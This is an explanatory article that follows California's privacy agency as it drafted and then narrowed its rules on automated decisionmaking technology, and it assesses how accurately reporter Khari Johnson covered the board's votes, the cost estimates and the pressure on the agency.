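# Khari Johnson's reporting on California's rules for automated decisionmaking

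## The reporter, the privacy agency and the first draft, 2018 to 2023

Khari Johnson is a technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California. In 2024 and 2025 he reported on the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) as it wrote rules for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal information to make decisions about people or help others make them. The agency's first draft covered hiring, lending, workplace monitoring and online advertising, but the final version was much narrower. Johnson's May 2025 report, which LAist also ran as *California regulator weakens AI rules*, described the main cuts. The board had removed behavioral advertising, which targets people using profiles of their online activity, from the draft rules and had narrowed the definition of ADMT. Agency staff expected 90 percent of the businesses originally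 covered to fall outside the rules.

Johnson has covered AI since 2016, when the news site VentureBeat made him the first hire for its AI channel, according to his biography at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. He later became a senior staff writer at WIRED, and CalMatters then hired him as its first technology reporter, according to Talking Biz News. His best preparation for covering a state board may have been an earlier job editing a local news site in Imperial Beach from 2010 to 2014, where he wrote a column explaining city council agendas in plain English before the meetings.

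His staff profile, CalMatters' *Khari Johnson*, describes how he started with stories about products and profit, then moved toward the effects of technology on society as he came across human rights abuses and extreme imbalances of power. He now tries to "tell stories about people harmed by AI and demand accountability", and he invites such people to contact him. That aim affects whom he interviews. His May 2025 report quotes two advocates for stronger rules. It summarizes the business objections but quotes no business representative, so readers have to go to the agency's transcripts for the business case in its proponents' own words.

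### The law behind the rules

California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, giving residents rights over the personal information that businesses collect and sell. The state attorney general was initially responsible for writing the detailed rules, and California Civil Code's *Section 1798.185* (2019) set a deadline of July 1, 2020. On November 3, 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 1949*, 2024). The measure amended the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which has a five-member board and, according to its staff, "got going in 2021" (CPPA, 2024). The agency writes rules, raises public awareness and enforces the law. Johnson pointed out in his March 2024 report, which KQED also published as *California Privacy Agency Advances AI Rules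 to Protect Consumer Data*, that many states leave enforcement of their privacy laws to an attorney general.

That report says a company is covered if it has annual revenue above $25 million or processes the personal data of more than 100,000 Californians. The company must do business in California but need not have its headquarters there, and the revenue threshold rises with inflation. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, gave the board rough estimates in December 2023, recorded in the CPPA's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023). He said 20,000 to 30,000 businesses seemed to meet the $25 million test, and doubling it to $50 million would reduce that to 10,000 to 20,000. He stressed that the estimates were very preliminary. They also left out companies with no physical presence in California, which the law still covers if they do business there.

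The CCPA's definition of "consumer" includes job applicants, employees and independent contractors, so the agency's lawyers saw no basis for leaving them out of the ADMT rules. Johnson emphasized this, writing that the draft went further in protecting workers than privacy bills in Colorado and Washington or Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The comparison with Colorado is accurate, since that state's law does not cover employee or contractor data, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the comparison with Europe does not hold up, because the GDPR does govern employee data, as a San Francisco lawyer had reminded the board at its December 2023 meeting.

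The agency's power over ADMT comes from a single clause of Proposition 24. The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) reproduces the clause, which requires the agency to write rules on people's "access and opt-out rights" when a business uses ADMT, including profiling. Under the clause, a business answering an access request must give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely outcome for the person.

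The clause does not say how much of a decision a machine must make before the rights apply, or which decisions count. Agency staff thought this gave them room to act. Kristen Anderson, an agency attorney, told the board that the clause was not limited to solely automated processing, or to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The later dispute over the agency's authority centered on this clause, which Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, read as a broad grant of power and business groups read as a narrow one.

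### How a California rule comes into force

A rule starts as a preliminary draft with no legal effect. Agency staff worked on the draft automated decisionmaking rules with a subcommittee of two board members, Lydia de la Torre and Vinhcent Le. Johnson dates the start of the process to November 2021, while Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, said the subcommittee started work in September of that year.

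The board discusses drafts in public and votes on whether staff should prepare them for formal rulemaking, the legal stage in which the agency publishes proposed rules and takes comments. Preparation is slow because staff have to write a statement of reasons and commission an economic assessment. Laird told the board that the package would then return for one more vote before public comment opened. A headline that the board has "advanced" a rule can therefore refer to a vote taken months before formal rulemaking begins.

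Public comment then runs for 45 days, and the agency must answer the comments before the board can adopt the rules. If the agency changes the text, it may take another round of comments. The agency generally has a year to finish once formal rulemaking begins, according to Consumer Reports' *What to Know about California’s Proposed Rules for Automated Decision-making Tech*. After adoption, the rules go to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which must approve them before they take effect. The board adopted the ADMT rules on July 24, 2025, the office approved them on September 22, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the page for the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

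### The draft of November 27, 2023

The agency published its first full draft on November 27, 2023. The draft defined ADMT as any system, software or process that handles personal information and uses computation "to make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking". The words "facilitate human decisionmaking" brought in tools that only advise a person, and Wilson Sonsini thought that, read broadly, they could cover ordinary data analysis in Microsoft Excel.

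Under the draft, a business had duties only if its technology met the definition and it used that technology in one of the ways listed. The agency had put forward some of those uses only as options for the board.

| Use of ADMT | Examples | Standing in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs and pay, health care | Main proposal |
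| Profiling employees, contractors, job applicants or students | Keystroke loggers, productivity monitors, location trackers | Main proposal |
| Profiling people in publicly accessible places | Facial recognition, license-plate recognition, Bluetooth tracking | Main proposal |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Evaluating someone's interests to choose which ads to show | Subcommittee's option for discussion |
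| Profiling people the business knows are under 16 | Any purpose | Additional option |
| Training ADMT on personal information | Any purpose | Additional option |

The CPPA's announcement, *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), presented behavioral advertising alongside the three main proposals without mentioning that advertising had weaker standing. Staff did recommend keeping all six uses at this stage so that the public could comment on them.

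For any use on the list, a business would have to give people a notice, a way to opt out and, on request, an explanation. Neelofer Shaikh, another agency attorney, gave the board the example of an employer that wants to run emotion-recognition software on a job interview. Johnson used much the same example in March 2024. Before the software processed anything about the applicant, the employer would have to send a "pre-use notice" stating its purpose for using the software. A phrase such as "to improve our services" would be too vague. The notice would also have to link to a plain-language account of the software's logic, what it produces, what part a human plays in the decision, and whether anyone has evaluated it for validity, reliability and fairness.

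The applicant could then opt out, and the employer could not penalize them for it. If they opted out before the interview, the employer could not use the software on them. If they opted out afterward, the employer would have 15 business days to stop, could not keep or use the information already processed, and would have to tell its contractors to do the same. It would have to wait a year before asking the applicant to opt back in. A cookie banner would not be a sufficient way to opt out.

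An applicant who went ahead could ask for an explanation later. The employer would have to disclose the tool's output (such as a score), how it used that output, what other factors it considered, and how the tool's logic applied to that person. It would also have to provide the range of possible outputs, so that people could see how they compared with others. If the employer turned an applicant down, the draft required it to tell them about the decision, their right to an explanation and where to complain.

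The opt-out right had four exceptions. Three covered security incidents, fraud and other illegal acts, and physical safety. The fourth covered goods or services that the consumer had specifically asked for, but only if the business had no reasonable alternative to ADMT. The draft presumed that an alternative existed if anyone in the same or a similar industry had ever provided something similar by other means. To rebut that presumption, the business had to show that the alternative would be futile, would give a less valid, reliable and fair result, or would impose extreme hardship. One of the draft's examples of futility was screening thousands of résumés without ADMT within hours for a same-day job. None of the exceptions applied to behavioral advertising, and a business would need consent before profiling children under 16 for ads.

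### The board's first discussion

The board took up the draft on December 8, 2023, along with companion rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments (documented reviews of the privacy risks in a use of personal information). Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had campaigned for Proposition 24, was among the draft's sharpest critics. He said the definition of ADMT covered "pretty much any software" and worried that employment and contracting decisions would include every choice by Uber or DoorDash about which driver gets a job. But he wanted the draft to keep behavioral advertising, the protections for under-16s and the option on training. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, attacked two of those three at the same meeting as rewriting the law.

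Mactaggart wanted to strike the opt-out for workers. He argued that employers use software to check whether truck drivers have slept enough or bank tellers are stealing, and that the draft would treat even a badge that records when someone arrives at work as profiling. In his view, employees should know about monitoring but should not be able to refuse it. He suggested a test based on what an employee could reasonably expect, which would allow employers to monitor a work computer but not to search for staff with expensive medical conditions before layoffs.

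De la Torre shared much of this concern but proposed a different remedy. She wanted a right to opt out of "intrusive profiling", with narrower exceptions, partly because people would understand a right with that name. She added that giving individuals rights would not necessarily make a system fair, and she thought risk assessments were a better tool for that. Shaikh answered that the statute did not define "intrusive", so the board would have to make the same difficult distinctions when defining it. Shaikh also defended covering workers, arguing that leaving a job is much harder than leaving a website. Johnson quoted that remark almost word for word in his report the following March.

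I find Shaikh's reply about definitions persuasive as far as it goes, but it did not meet de la Torre's point about routine technology.

She had asked staff for an example of non-intrusive profiling from which workers still needed to be able to opt out. Staff offered only intrusive examples, such as keystroke trackers and automated emotion assessment.

Urban preferred to begin with strong protections and relax them if they proved unworkable. She said companies were already building these systems, and that it is easier to "bake privacy in than to bolt it on afterwards". She also cited Karen Levy's research on the intense surveillance of long-haul truck drivers. Urban said it was not clear that this surveillance served safety, and that some of it existed to make drivers go faster.

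Jeffrey Worthe, another board member, feared that the exception for requested services was so broad that "you could drive a lot of things through it". Mactaggart thought it was too hard to qualify for, since a small business that had bought a software package might have to prove that no alternative existed. De la Torre pointed out that employees do not request services from their employer, so the exception would do little for employers.

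Members of the public spoke next. The Bay Area Council, which represents large employers, called the definitions of AI and automated decisionmaking overly broad and objected to making company boards approve risk assessments. CalChamber urged the agency not to act before the legislature and the governor. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, supported the draft. Consumer Reports particularly liked the broad definition, because a tool can be risky even when a human reviewer can intervene. In its own article on the rules, it warned that reviewers may rubber-stamp what a machine recommends.

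In his March 2024 report, Johnson describes this meeting briefly and mentions only the requests from business groups. The transcript shows that two of the five board members also had serious doubts already about the breadth of the draft. Both still joined the 5–0 vote that closed the discussion, which sent the ADMT rules back to staff for revision after individual feedback from each member.

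## The draft advances, March to November 2024

On March 8, 2024, the board met in Oakland and voted 3–2 to advance a revised draft. Johnson covered the meeting in the story that KQED republished, and wrote that rules on how businesses use AI were becoming clear for the first time. Jennifer Urban, Vinhcent Le and Jeffrey Worthe voted yes, while Alastair Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre voted no, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

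Johnson's story also ran in Piedmont Exedra as *Large California companies will soon face new rules on how they use AI*, a headline that overstated how close the rules were. A yes vote by the board only allowed staff to start the paperwork. According to the CPPA transcript, Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, had opened the discussion by telling the board that it was neither adopting rules nor starting formal rulemaking that day.

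### What the draft would have required

Johnson described businesses' duties much as they had stood in the November 2023 draft. Businesses would have to give notice, let people opt out without penalty, and provide an explanation on request. He listed the decisions covered, including those about pay, demotion, housing, insurance, health care and the expulsion of students.

He thought the process unique because it affected workers and students as well as consumers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) gave examples involving both workers and students. A rideshare company that used software to assign rides and set drivers' fares and bonuses would be making significant decisions about those drivers. A college would be too if it used software to admit students, award diplomas or suspend people. Later that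 month, Bloomberg Law's *Unions Look to Sway California Privacy Agency on Worker AI Rules* (2024) described a new lobbying fight between unions and the state's technology companies.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told the board that California was the first and only place where employees were getting critical information about their data. Research she co-wrote found that workplace surveillance was increasing, often at small and mid-sized companies that knew little about how the tools they had bought worked. She told Johnson that she worried more about algorithms treating workers like machines than about AI eliminating jobs.

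Johnson also wrote that employers would have to carry out risk assessments to evaluate how their technology performed. In these assessments, a business also had to weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of using their information, and it could not go ahead if the risks were greater.

The biggest change for workers was that staff had added two exceptions to the right to opt out. A business could refuse an opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It could also refuse if it had checked that the tool worked as intended and did not discriminate, and had put safeguards in place. The existing exception for security, fraud prevention and safety remained.

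| Use of ADMT | When a business could refuse an opt-out |
|---|---|
| Lending, housing, insurance, health care, firing and other significant decisions | Human appeal, or security |
| Hiring, admissions, assigning work and setting pay | Human appeal, testing and safeguards, or security |
| Systematic monitoring of workers, job applicants or students | Testing and safeguards, or security |
| Systematic monitoring of public places | Security |
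| Behavioral advertising | Never |
| Training ADMT on personal information | Never |

These exceptions undercut the example Johnson used to explain the draft. He wrote that a job candidate could opt out if an employer wanted to use AI to predict their emotional state or personality during an interview. But hiring was one of the decisions for which a business could deny the opt-out if it tested the technology. Staff also proposed requiring any business that analyzed people's faces, voices or gestures for such a decision to test the technology to the same standard. So an employer that followed the testing rule for emotion recognition could apparently have refused the candidate's opt-out. The candidate would still have received a notice and could have asked for an explanation.

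Johnson reported that labor and digital rights groups objected to the loss of an opt-out that earlier versions had included. He did not explain the exceptions, so a reader could not tell that they affected the interview example.

### The dispute over "substantially facilitates"

Johnson's report focused on a different change, to the technology the rules would cover. The November 2023 draft covered technology that "facilitates" human decisions. The March draft covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking, or "substantially facilitates" it, meaning that a person uses the output as "a key factor". For example, a score would count if a reviewer used it as a primary factor in deciding whom to hire.

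More than 20 labor unions and digital rights groups, including the California Labor Federation, told the agency in a letter that companies could easily deny that their tools met this test. A company that decided its software was only a minor factor would not have to notify applicants or let them opt out. It also would not have to file an ADMT risk assessment, so the agency might never learn that the software existed.

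Two speakers at the meeting gave the board reasons to take this seriously. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association said that hospitals and developers often call their algorithms advisory when someone challenges them. Yet nurses in the union's surveys reported that they risked discipline for not following the recommendations, and O'Neal added that time pressure and fear of liability also push staff to follow them. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports pointed to New York City's law on bias in hiring software, where researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had found that similar wording hampered compliance. The New York evidence is probably stronger, since it concerns a law already in force.

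Le, who had worked on the first draft, shared the worry. Johnson quoted his warning that the board should make sure the wording "doesn't become a big loophole". At the meeting Le also suggested that if a company's decisions matched the software's output about four-fifths of the time, the agency could treat that as a possible sign that the software was substantially facilitating them. The agency would then not have to rely only on the company's own description, although a careful reviewer might also agree with a good tool most of the time. Le did not think the problem should hold up the draft, and he voted for it.

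### The case that the draft was too broad

Mactaggart disagreed. Johnson reported that he called the definition "extraordinarily broad" because people in most offices now look at software output before making decisions. He thought the real concern was a machine denying someone a loan with no human involved. Under the draft, a loan officer who spent a long time weighing several outputs could still count as using ADMT.

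He preferred Colorado's approach, under which a business can refuse an opt-out if a person is involved in the decision. Le replied that the new human appeal exception was nearly the same. Le was partly right, since both systems let a business avoid the opt-out by involving a person. But in Colorado that person takes part in the original decision, while in California they might get involved only after someone appealed. The appeal exception also did not cover advertising, training or surveillance, where California's draft went well beyond Colorado's law.

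Staff tried to answer the complaint that the draft covered all software. Neelofer Shaikh, the agency attorney, pointed to a new list of excluded tools, including calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets. But a listed tool was excluded only if it did not execute, replace or substantially facilitate a decision, which was already the test for ADMT. The list may have reassured businesses, but read literally, it excluded almost nothing new.

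As an example of ADMT, the draft gave a spreadsheet formula that picks which employees to fire. De la Torre asked whether the formula she used to combine her students' coursework and participation grades also counted. Urban thought the spreadsheet only calculated grades by a standard de la Torre had set. Le said a blanket exemption for spreadsheets would not work, because someone could build an entire machine learning system in Excel. They agreed that the example needed clarifying, but nobody offered a better distinction.

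Mactaggart also objected to risk assessments. Johnson reported him as saying that every business would have to do one, though at another point Mactaggart said "every covered business", which excludes companies below the law's thresholds. Even the narrower claim was exaggerated, but less than it sounds, because the draft also required an assessment from any business that sold or shared personal information and from most that handled sensitive information. Many companies would therefore have needed one however the board defined ADMT.

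This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what privacy means. Mactaggart said the statute was about harm to privacy, and that fairness in lending or hiring, though important, was a different subject. Le considered it a privacy harm when a company used his data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about him. Urban said personal information does no harm until someone does something with it. The statute supports parts of both views, since it ties risk assessments to "significant risk" to privacy or security but also requires the agency to write opt-out rules for ADMT.

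Business groups also wanted a narrower draft. Johnson recalled the Bay Area Council's earlier complaint about the definitions and noted that its members include Amazon, Google and Meta. At the March meeting, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said the advertising rules would reach even companies advertising to their own customers. She also argued that letting people opt out of training would produce worse models and raise the risk of bias. Le, who had supported this opt-out, conceded that this could happen if many people from one demographic group opted out, and wanted public comment on the issue.

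### Whether to wait

De la Torre was mainly concerned about a lawsuit. Law firms had been telling the board that it was exceeding its authority, and she thought the agency would struggle in court without a unanimous board. She gave Mactaggart's view particular weight because he had been behind the ballot measure the board was interpreting, though he said, "I don't think I'm that special."

She proposed a two-month delay so that a subcommittee including Mactaggart could work on the scope. She also wanted to hear from the governor's office, because a commenter had claimed the draft conflicted with Governor Newsom's executive order on AI. Laird saw no conflict. He said staff had briefed the governor's office on the new version but had received no comment.

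Worthe answered that the board had argued over the same language for too long and should get outside opinions. Johnson mistakenly reported him as saying that the meaningful vote would come when the board finished taking public feedback and began formal rulemaking. Worthe said the vote that mattered was the one "once we are ready to adopt", which comes at the end of formal rulemaking. Johnson also placed public comment before formal rulemaking, but it is the main part of that process.

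Le had a tactical reason for going ahead with a broad draft. He said industry comments the most, so companies would readily explain where the rules went too far, while few groups had the resources to argue for expanding a narrow draft. Cutting a draft also lowers its estimated cost, and expanding one raises it. Urban found this persuasive. Nobody dwelt on the risk that a broad draft would enter the public debate with a high cost estimate.

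Johnson reported that roughly 90 percent of feedback so far had come from business lobbyists, which seems to support Le's point about industry. The figure came from Ashkan Soltani, the agency's executive director, who attributed the 90 percent more loosely to "lobby groups and some advocacy groups, but a lot of industry groups". His rough spoken estimate therefore includes some of industry's opponents. It also covers two or three thousand pages of comments made since September 2021, including those on the agency's earlier, more general privacy rules, so it does not measure the response to the March draft. Soltani mentioned it to explain why staff planned to tour the state before formal rulemaking and encourage ordinary people to comment.

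### The vote to begin formal rulemaking

Johnson told readers to expect another vote in July 2024 and no final vote for about a year. The July vote was delayed. Soltani had warned in March that major changes could add four months, because staff would have to redo the economic analysis. "The idea of four more months terrifies me," Le said. In October, Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider (2024) noted in *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* that the agency had signaled a vote for November 8. Johnson's forecast for the final vote held up better, since the board adopted the final rules in July 2025, sixteen months after his report.

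The November vote was 4–1, with only Mactaggart opposed (IAPP, 2024). De la Torre, who had said in March that she was stepping down, had left the board, and Drew Liebert had joined it. The disputed definition had not changed since March. According to Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Holds November Meeting, Advances New Regulations* (2024), the proposal still covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions.

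Mactaggart now suggested deleting articles 10 and 11, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*. Those articles contained the risk assessment and ADMT rules in the March draft, so he was proposing to cut the core of the package. He objected that the rules would treat regression analysis, a decades-old statistical method, as automated decisionmaking. He also said they would let people opt out even of contextual ads, which are based on the page someone is reading rather than on a profile. "At some meaningful level this will break the Internet," he said.

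Despite the wide margin, some members who voted yes had doubts. Le, who had warned about a loophole in March, now said he did not want risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation. Worthe asked why he should feel comforted if nothing had changed from a business perspective. But narrowing the text before public comment would have taken nearly another year, and Urban argued that the agency had a legal duty to act. CalChamber had already sued the agency for being late with its regulations, so further delay also carried a legal risk.

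Cost had also become a larger part of the debate. The agency estimated that the draft rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion and lead to tens of thousands of lost jobs as businesses adapted, although staff expected the losses to be short-term and the benefits to last. Public comment opened on November 22, with a hearing and deadline set for January 14, 2025.

At the end of the November 8 meeting, Soltani announced that he would resign in January, before the rules were finished. He had become the agency's first executive director in October 2021, after a 3–2 board vote, and had built its staff to 45. The board had not yet announced a successor.

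## Pressure on the agency and the cut-back draft, November 2024 to May 2025

Public comment on the draft closed on February 19, 2025, five weeks later than planned. The agency had received 630 submissions, according to the transcript of its April 4 meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign in favor of the ADMT rules, about 165 from industry groups and 13 from civil society organizations. The campaign meant that most submissions supported the draft, but industry wrote nearly nine in ten of the rest, close to the share Soltani had given for earlier comments. A joint letter from 56 labor and advocacy groups counted as one submission.

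### The case against the draft

CalChamber, which was still suing the agency, made the broadest objection. Its representative, Ben Golombek, told the board on April 4 that the draft departed from established global frameworks, underestimated costs and "dramatically overreaches the agency's authority". CalChamber argued that the agency's job under the statute was to clarify how people's access and opt-out rights apply to ADMT, and that the draft went beyond this into general AI regulation. It wanted the rules to cover only significant decisions that software makes without human oversight. TechNet, a technology trade group, and speakers for Hispanic and African American chambers of commerce asked for much the same limit.

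Mactaggart agreed that the draft went far beyond the statute, but his account of the statute's origins partly undercuts that argument. He told the board that Proposition 24's drafters had taken the ADMT language from Europe's GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They left out "solely" on purpose because they thought it would create a huge loophole. He now wished they had kept it. Later in the meeting he said the drafters had pictured something much narrower, for fully automated decisions with real legal effects, which is hard to reconcile with their deliberate omission of "solely."

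Johnson reported in May 2025, in a story that also ran as Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*, that business groups, lawmakers and Governor Newsom had objected to the rules. They said the rules would be costly, might stifle innovation and would usurp the authority of the legislature, which was considering many AI bills of its own. But those bills did not necessarily call for weaker rules. Laird told the board that the legislature's proposals mostly resembled the broadest definition of ADMT under consideration, which covered software that merely assists a person. He thought a narrower rule would leave the legislature room to go further.

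Cost was another concern. Besides the $3.5 billion estimate, Mactaggart cited the agency's forecasts of 98,000 lost jobs and $31 billion in lost investment in the early years. He said critics considered the agency's estimate far too low because it counted only the effect on California businesses. Golombek compared the cost to a massive tax increase. The Bay Area Council estimated that compliance would cost more than $14 billion over ten years.

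Worthe was more bothered by how uncertain the estimates were. A letter from the state's Department of Finance estimated the effect on California's economy at anywhere from a $30 billion loss to a $280 billion gain. He said that if nobody knew the answer, they should just say so. Laird replied that there was little data to work with, and that Colorado had also been unable to estimate what its risk assessments would cost.

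Urban pointed out that most of the estimated cost came from the annual cybersecurity audits that the statute required. The ADMT rules accounted for $834 million, less than a quarter of the $3.5 billion total. The total was therefore a weak argument against the ADMT rules in particular, although their cost was still large.

### The board narrows the draft, April 4

Four of the five board members attended the April 4 meeting. Le had left the board, and Brandie Nonnecke, a newer member, was absent. Tom Kemp, who had replaced Soltani as executive director, was two days into the job.

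Mactaggart warned that if the board passed the rules, "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties". He listed six likely challenges. Critics said the cybersecurity rules were too prescriptive, that the agency had invented the term "behavioral advertising", and that the draft would destroy businesses' ability to advertise to their own customers. They also said that both the risk assessments and the pre-use notices would violate the First Amendment by compelling businesses to speak, and that the statute contained too little about ADMT to support such extensive rules. Mactaggart added that the draft would help those who wanted Congress to override California's privacy law altogether.

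He proposed pausing the rules while staff wrote a report on how to make them withstand these challenges. Urban answered that the agency's lawyers had been considering legal risk from the beginning. She and Drew Liebert also objected to discussing the lawyers' advice in public, which Liebert thought would show opponents how to build a lawsuit. When Laird asked whether the board just wanted the options with the least litigation risk, Urban said no. The board never voted on the motion, because staff agreed to give members the legal advice confidentially.

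Mactaggart didn't get his pause, but he got much of the narrowing he wanted. Staff offered the board three definitions of ADMT: a broader one, one based on Colorado's rules and the GDPR, and the one CalChamber preferred, which covered only fully automated decisions. The board chose the second, which would exempt a business if a qualified person took part in the decision. Laird explained that this person would need to know how to use the technology and interpret its output, so a business could not rely on just anyone clicking "approve".

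Staff recommended dropping behavioral advertising from the draft to make the rules simpler to implement, and nobody on the board objected. Mactaggart apologized for having supported including it, saying he had confused it with "cross-context" behavioral advertising, which uses information about people's activity across different businesses. The draft had also covered first-party advertising, where a company uses what it knows about its own customers to choose their ads. Mactaggart also argued again that the rules would stop contextual ads from working, but an agency attorney confirmed that the draft's definition of behavioral advertising excluded them.

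The board also told staff to remove insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions. It wanted references to artificial intelligence taken out of the provisions on training. Worthe believed the term appeared 17 times.

The board found work assignments harder to settle. Mactaggart said the agency couldn't "kill the gig economy", citing a comment that California had 660 million work assignments in the previous year. He didn't think each one should count as a significant decision. Urban was more concerned about gig workers who lose access to a platform without knowing what information led to the decision. The board asked staff for examples before deciding about work assignments and the monitoring of workers and public places.

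Worthe said he would rather take one step now and a bigger one later. Urban and Le had favored the opposite approach of starting broad, but the process was still working roughly as Le had expected. Worthe recalled that he and Le had both wanted to put the draft before the public first, and the board was now responding to the public's comments. Most of the detailed objections came from industry.

### The advocates' answer and Newsom's letter

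Supporters of the broader draft spoke after the board had given its directions. Mishal Khan, a colleague of Annette Bernhardt at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, asked for a wider definition of automated decisionmaking technology, stronger notice for workers and a meaningful right to opt out. She also wanted workers and unions to have a role in risk assessments, since they know how the tools affect people on the job.

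Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, worried that businesses would have people review decisions only as a formality. She described an investigation into a health insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each claim. Earlier that day, Urban had cited a similar case, in which one doctor made 60,000 decisions in a month, to argue against limiting the rules to "solely" automated decisions. Urban noted that the agency's law didn't cover this particular use. Chintala thought the version the board had just chosen might still let a company count such reviews as human involvement.

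Later in April, nearly 30 unions and digital rights and privacy groups wrote to urge the agency to keep working on AI rules. Johnson reports that Newsom sent his own letter about a week later. The governor agreed with the critics about the agency's authority and supported rolling the rules back. On April 25, KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* quoted his warning that the rules could have unintended consequences and "impose substantial costs". The article also quoted Jake Snow of the ACLU of Northern California, who thought that Newsom's letter repeated industry talking points and that the agency had broad authority to write the rules.

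Newsom's letter could not have caused the board's main decisions, because the board had made them about three weeks earlier. But he may still have had influence. His office had offered no comment on the March 2024 draft, but he wrote that it had raised these concerns with agency staff "over the last year", so staff knew his position well before April 4. The letter may also have affected the questions the board had left open, such as workplace monitoring, which staff were still working on when it arrived. Public records don't show how much the private conversations mattered. At the April 4 meeting, members talked far more about lawsuits, costs and the legislature than about the governor's wishes.

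### The vote on May 1

The board took up the revised text on May 1. Laird said the cuts reflected the preferences members had expressed on April 4 and staff's review of more comments, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). He also rejected the main legal argument against the earlier draft, saying "The Agency has authority to do everything we've been talking about," and told members they were free to go back to stronger protections. In effect, the agency's top lawyer was disagreeing with the governor about a week after the governor's letter became public, while recommending that the board send out a draft the governor would like better.

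The agency had reason to settle because it had to submit final rules by November 2025 or restart the rulemaking process. The slides for the meeting, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Potential Modifications to Proposed Regulations* (2025), show that the changes went beyond the big disputes. For example, businesses could combine the ADMT notice with another privacy notice and would no longer have to involve their boards of directors in cybersecurity audits.

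Johnson reported that the vote was unanimous. Urban and Mactaggart had disagreed about the draft since 2023, so voting together was a change, but it didn't mean they agreed on what the law allowed. Urban had said in April that the agency had the authority to regulate behavioral advertising and was choosing how far to use it "at this time". The vote sent the changed text out for more public comment, which Johnson said would last until June 2, but did not adopt the rules.

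### Johnson's account of the retreat

In a report published the following week, Johnson describes the agency as "retreating" from an attempt to regulate AI and other automation. He attributes the vote to pressure from businesses, lawmakers and Newsom. He also links it to the departures of Le and Soltani, who he says were seen as pro-consumer.

Johnson's account leaves out the April 4 meeting. He goes from the advocates' letter to Newsom's letter and then to the vote, and the subheading says the change followed "pressure from the governor". A reader would naturally conclude that the board gave in to Newsom's letter. The board members' departures are also weaker evidence than they look. The board would have had to review the draft after public comment whoever its members were. Urban, Worthe and Liebert had all voted to begin formal rulemaking, and they took part in narrowing the draft. Le might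 have argued for keeping more of it, but he would have needed two more votes to keep anything the others wanted to cut.

Johnson describes the main cuts correctly, including the removal of the phrase "artificial intelligence", but his account of the advertising change is incomplete. He says the earlier draft would have required risk assessments for behavioral advertising. It would also have given people notice and a right to opt out, so more was cut than he suggests. The change mostly affected first-party ads, though. Agency attorneys told the board in April that businesses selling or sharing personal information would still have to do risk assessments, and that people could still opt out of cross-context advertising under existing law.

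Kara Williams, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Johnson that the rules had become "weaker and weaker" with each version, and that this seemed to track pressure from industry. She was broadly right, although the definition of ADMT had stayed the same between March and November 2024. Johnson also quoted a statement from Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. She asked what the point of the rules would be by the time the agency published them.

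The third quotation comes from Nonnecke, who warned that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded". The transcript shows that she was asking for clearer standards for risk assessments, but Johnson places the quotation just after the complaint that employers could avoid the rules by calling their tools advisory, which makes it sound like a criticism of the narrower definition. Nonnecke had mentioned state and federal bills that might provide such standards, and she sympathized with businesses that had to pay for assessments without knowing whether the assessor was competent. An agency attorney replied that an executive would have to vouch for the information each business submitted, and that the agency could ask for the full assessments. Nonnecke's concern still has some force, since businesses could do the assessments themselves and would not have to publish them.

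Quoting Golombek would have given the report a business voice and shown that CalChamber wanted more cuts even after the board agreed to remove behavioral advertising. He said that discussion was probably the first step in the right direction since the process began.

On June 11 Johnson told the story again in a two-minute video, PBS SoCal's *CA Eases AI Rules After Pressure from Tech Giants* (2025). The video keeps his account of the pressure and the cuts but drops the quotations, the departures and all the cost figures. Its written description refers to "the final rules", but in the video Johnson correctly calls them draft rules, since the board had not yet adopted them.

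### What the savings measured

Johnson reported that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Without more context, readers could take both figures to apply to the entire package of rules.

The drop from $834 million to $143 million is 83 percent, which matches the saving that staff gave on May 1 for the automated decisionmaking rules alone. The cost of the whole package reportedly fell 64 percent from about $3.5 billion, which would leave roughly $1.3 billion.

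| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | First-year cost of the original package, including cybersecurity audits |
| $834 million | First-year cost of the original ADMT rules |
| $143 million | First-year cost of the ADMT rules after the cuts |
| $207 million | First-year cost of the original risk assessment rules |
| More than $14 billion | The Bay Area Council's ten-year figure for the original package |

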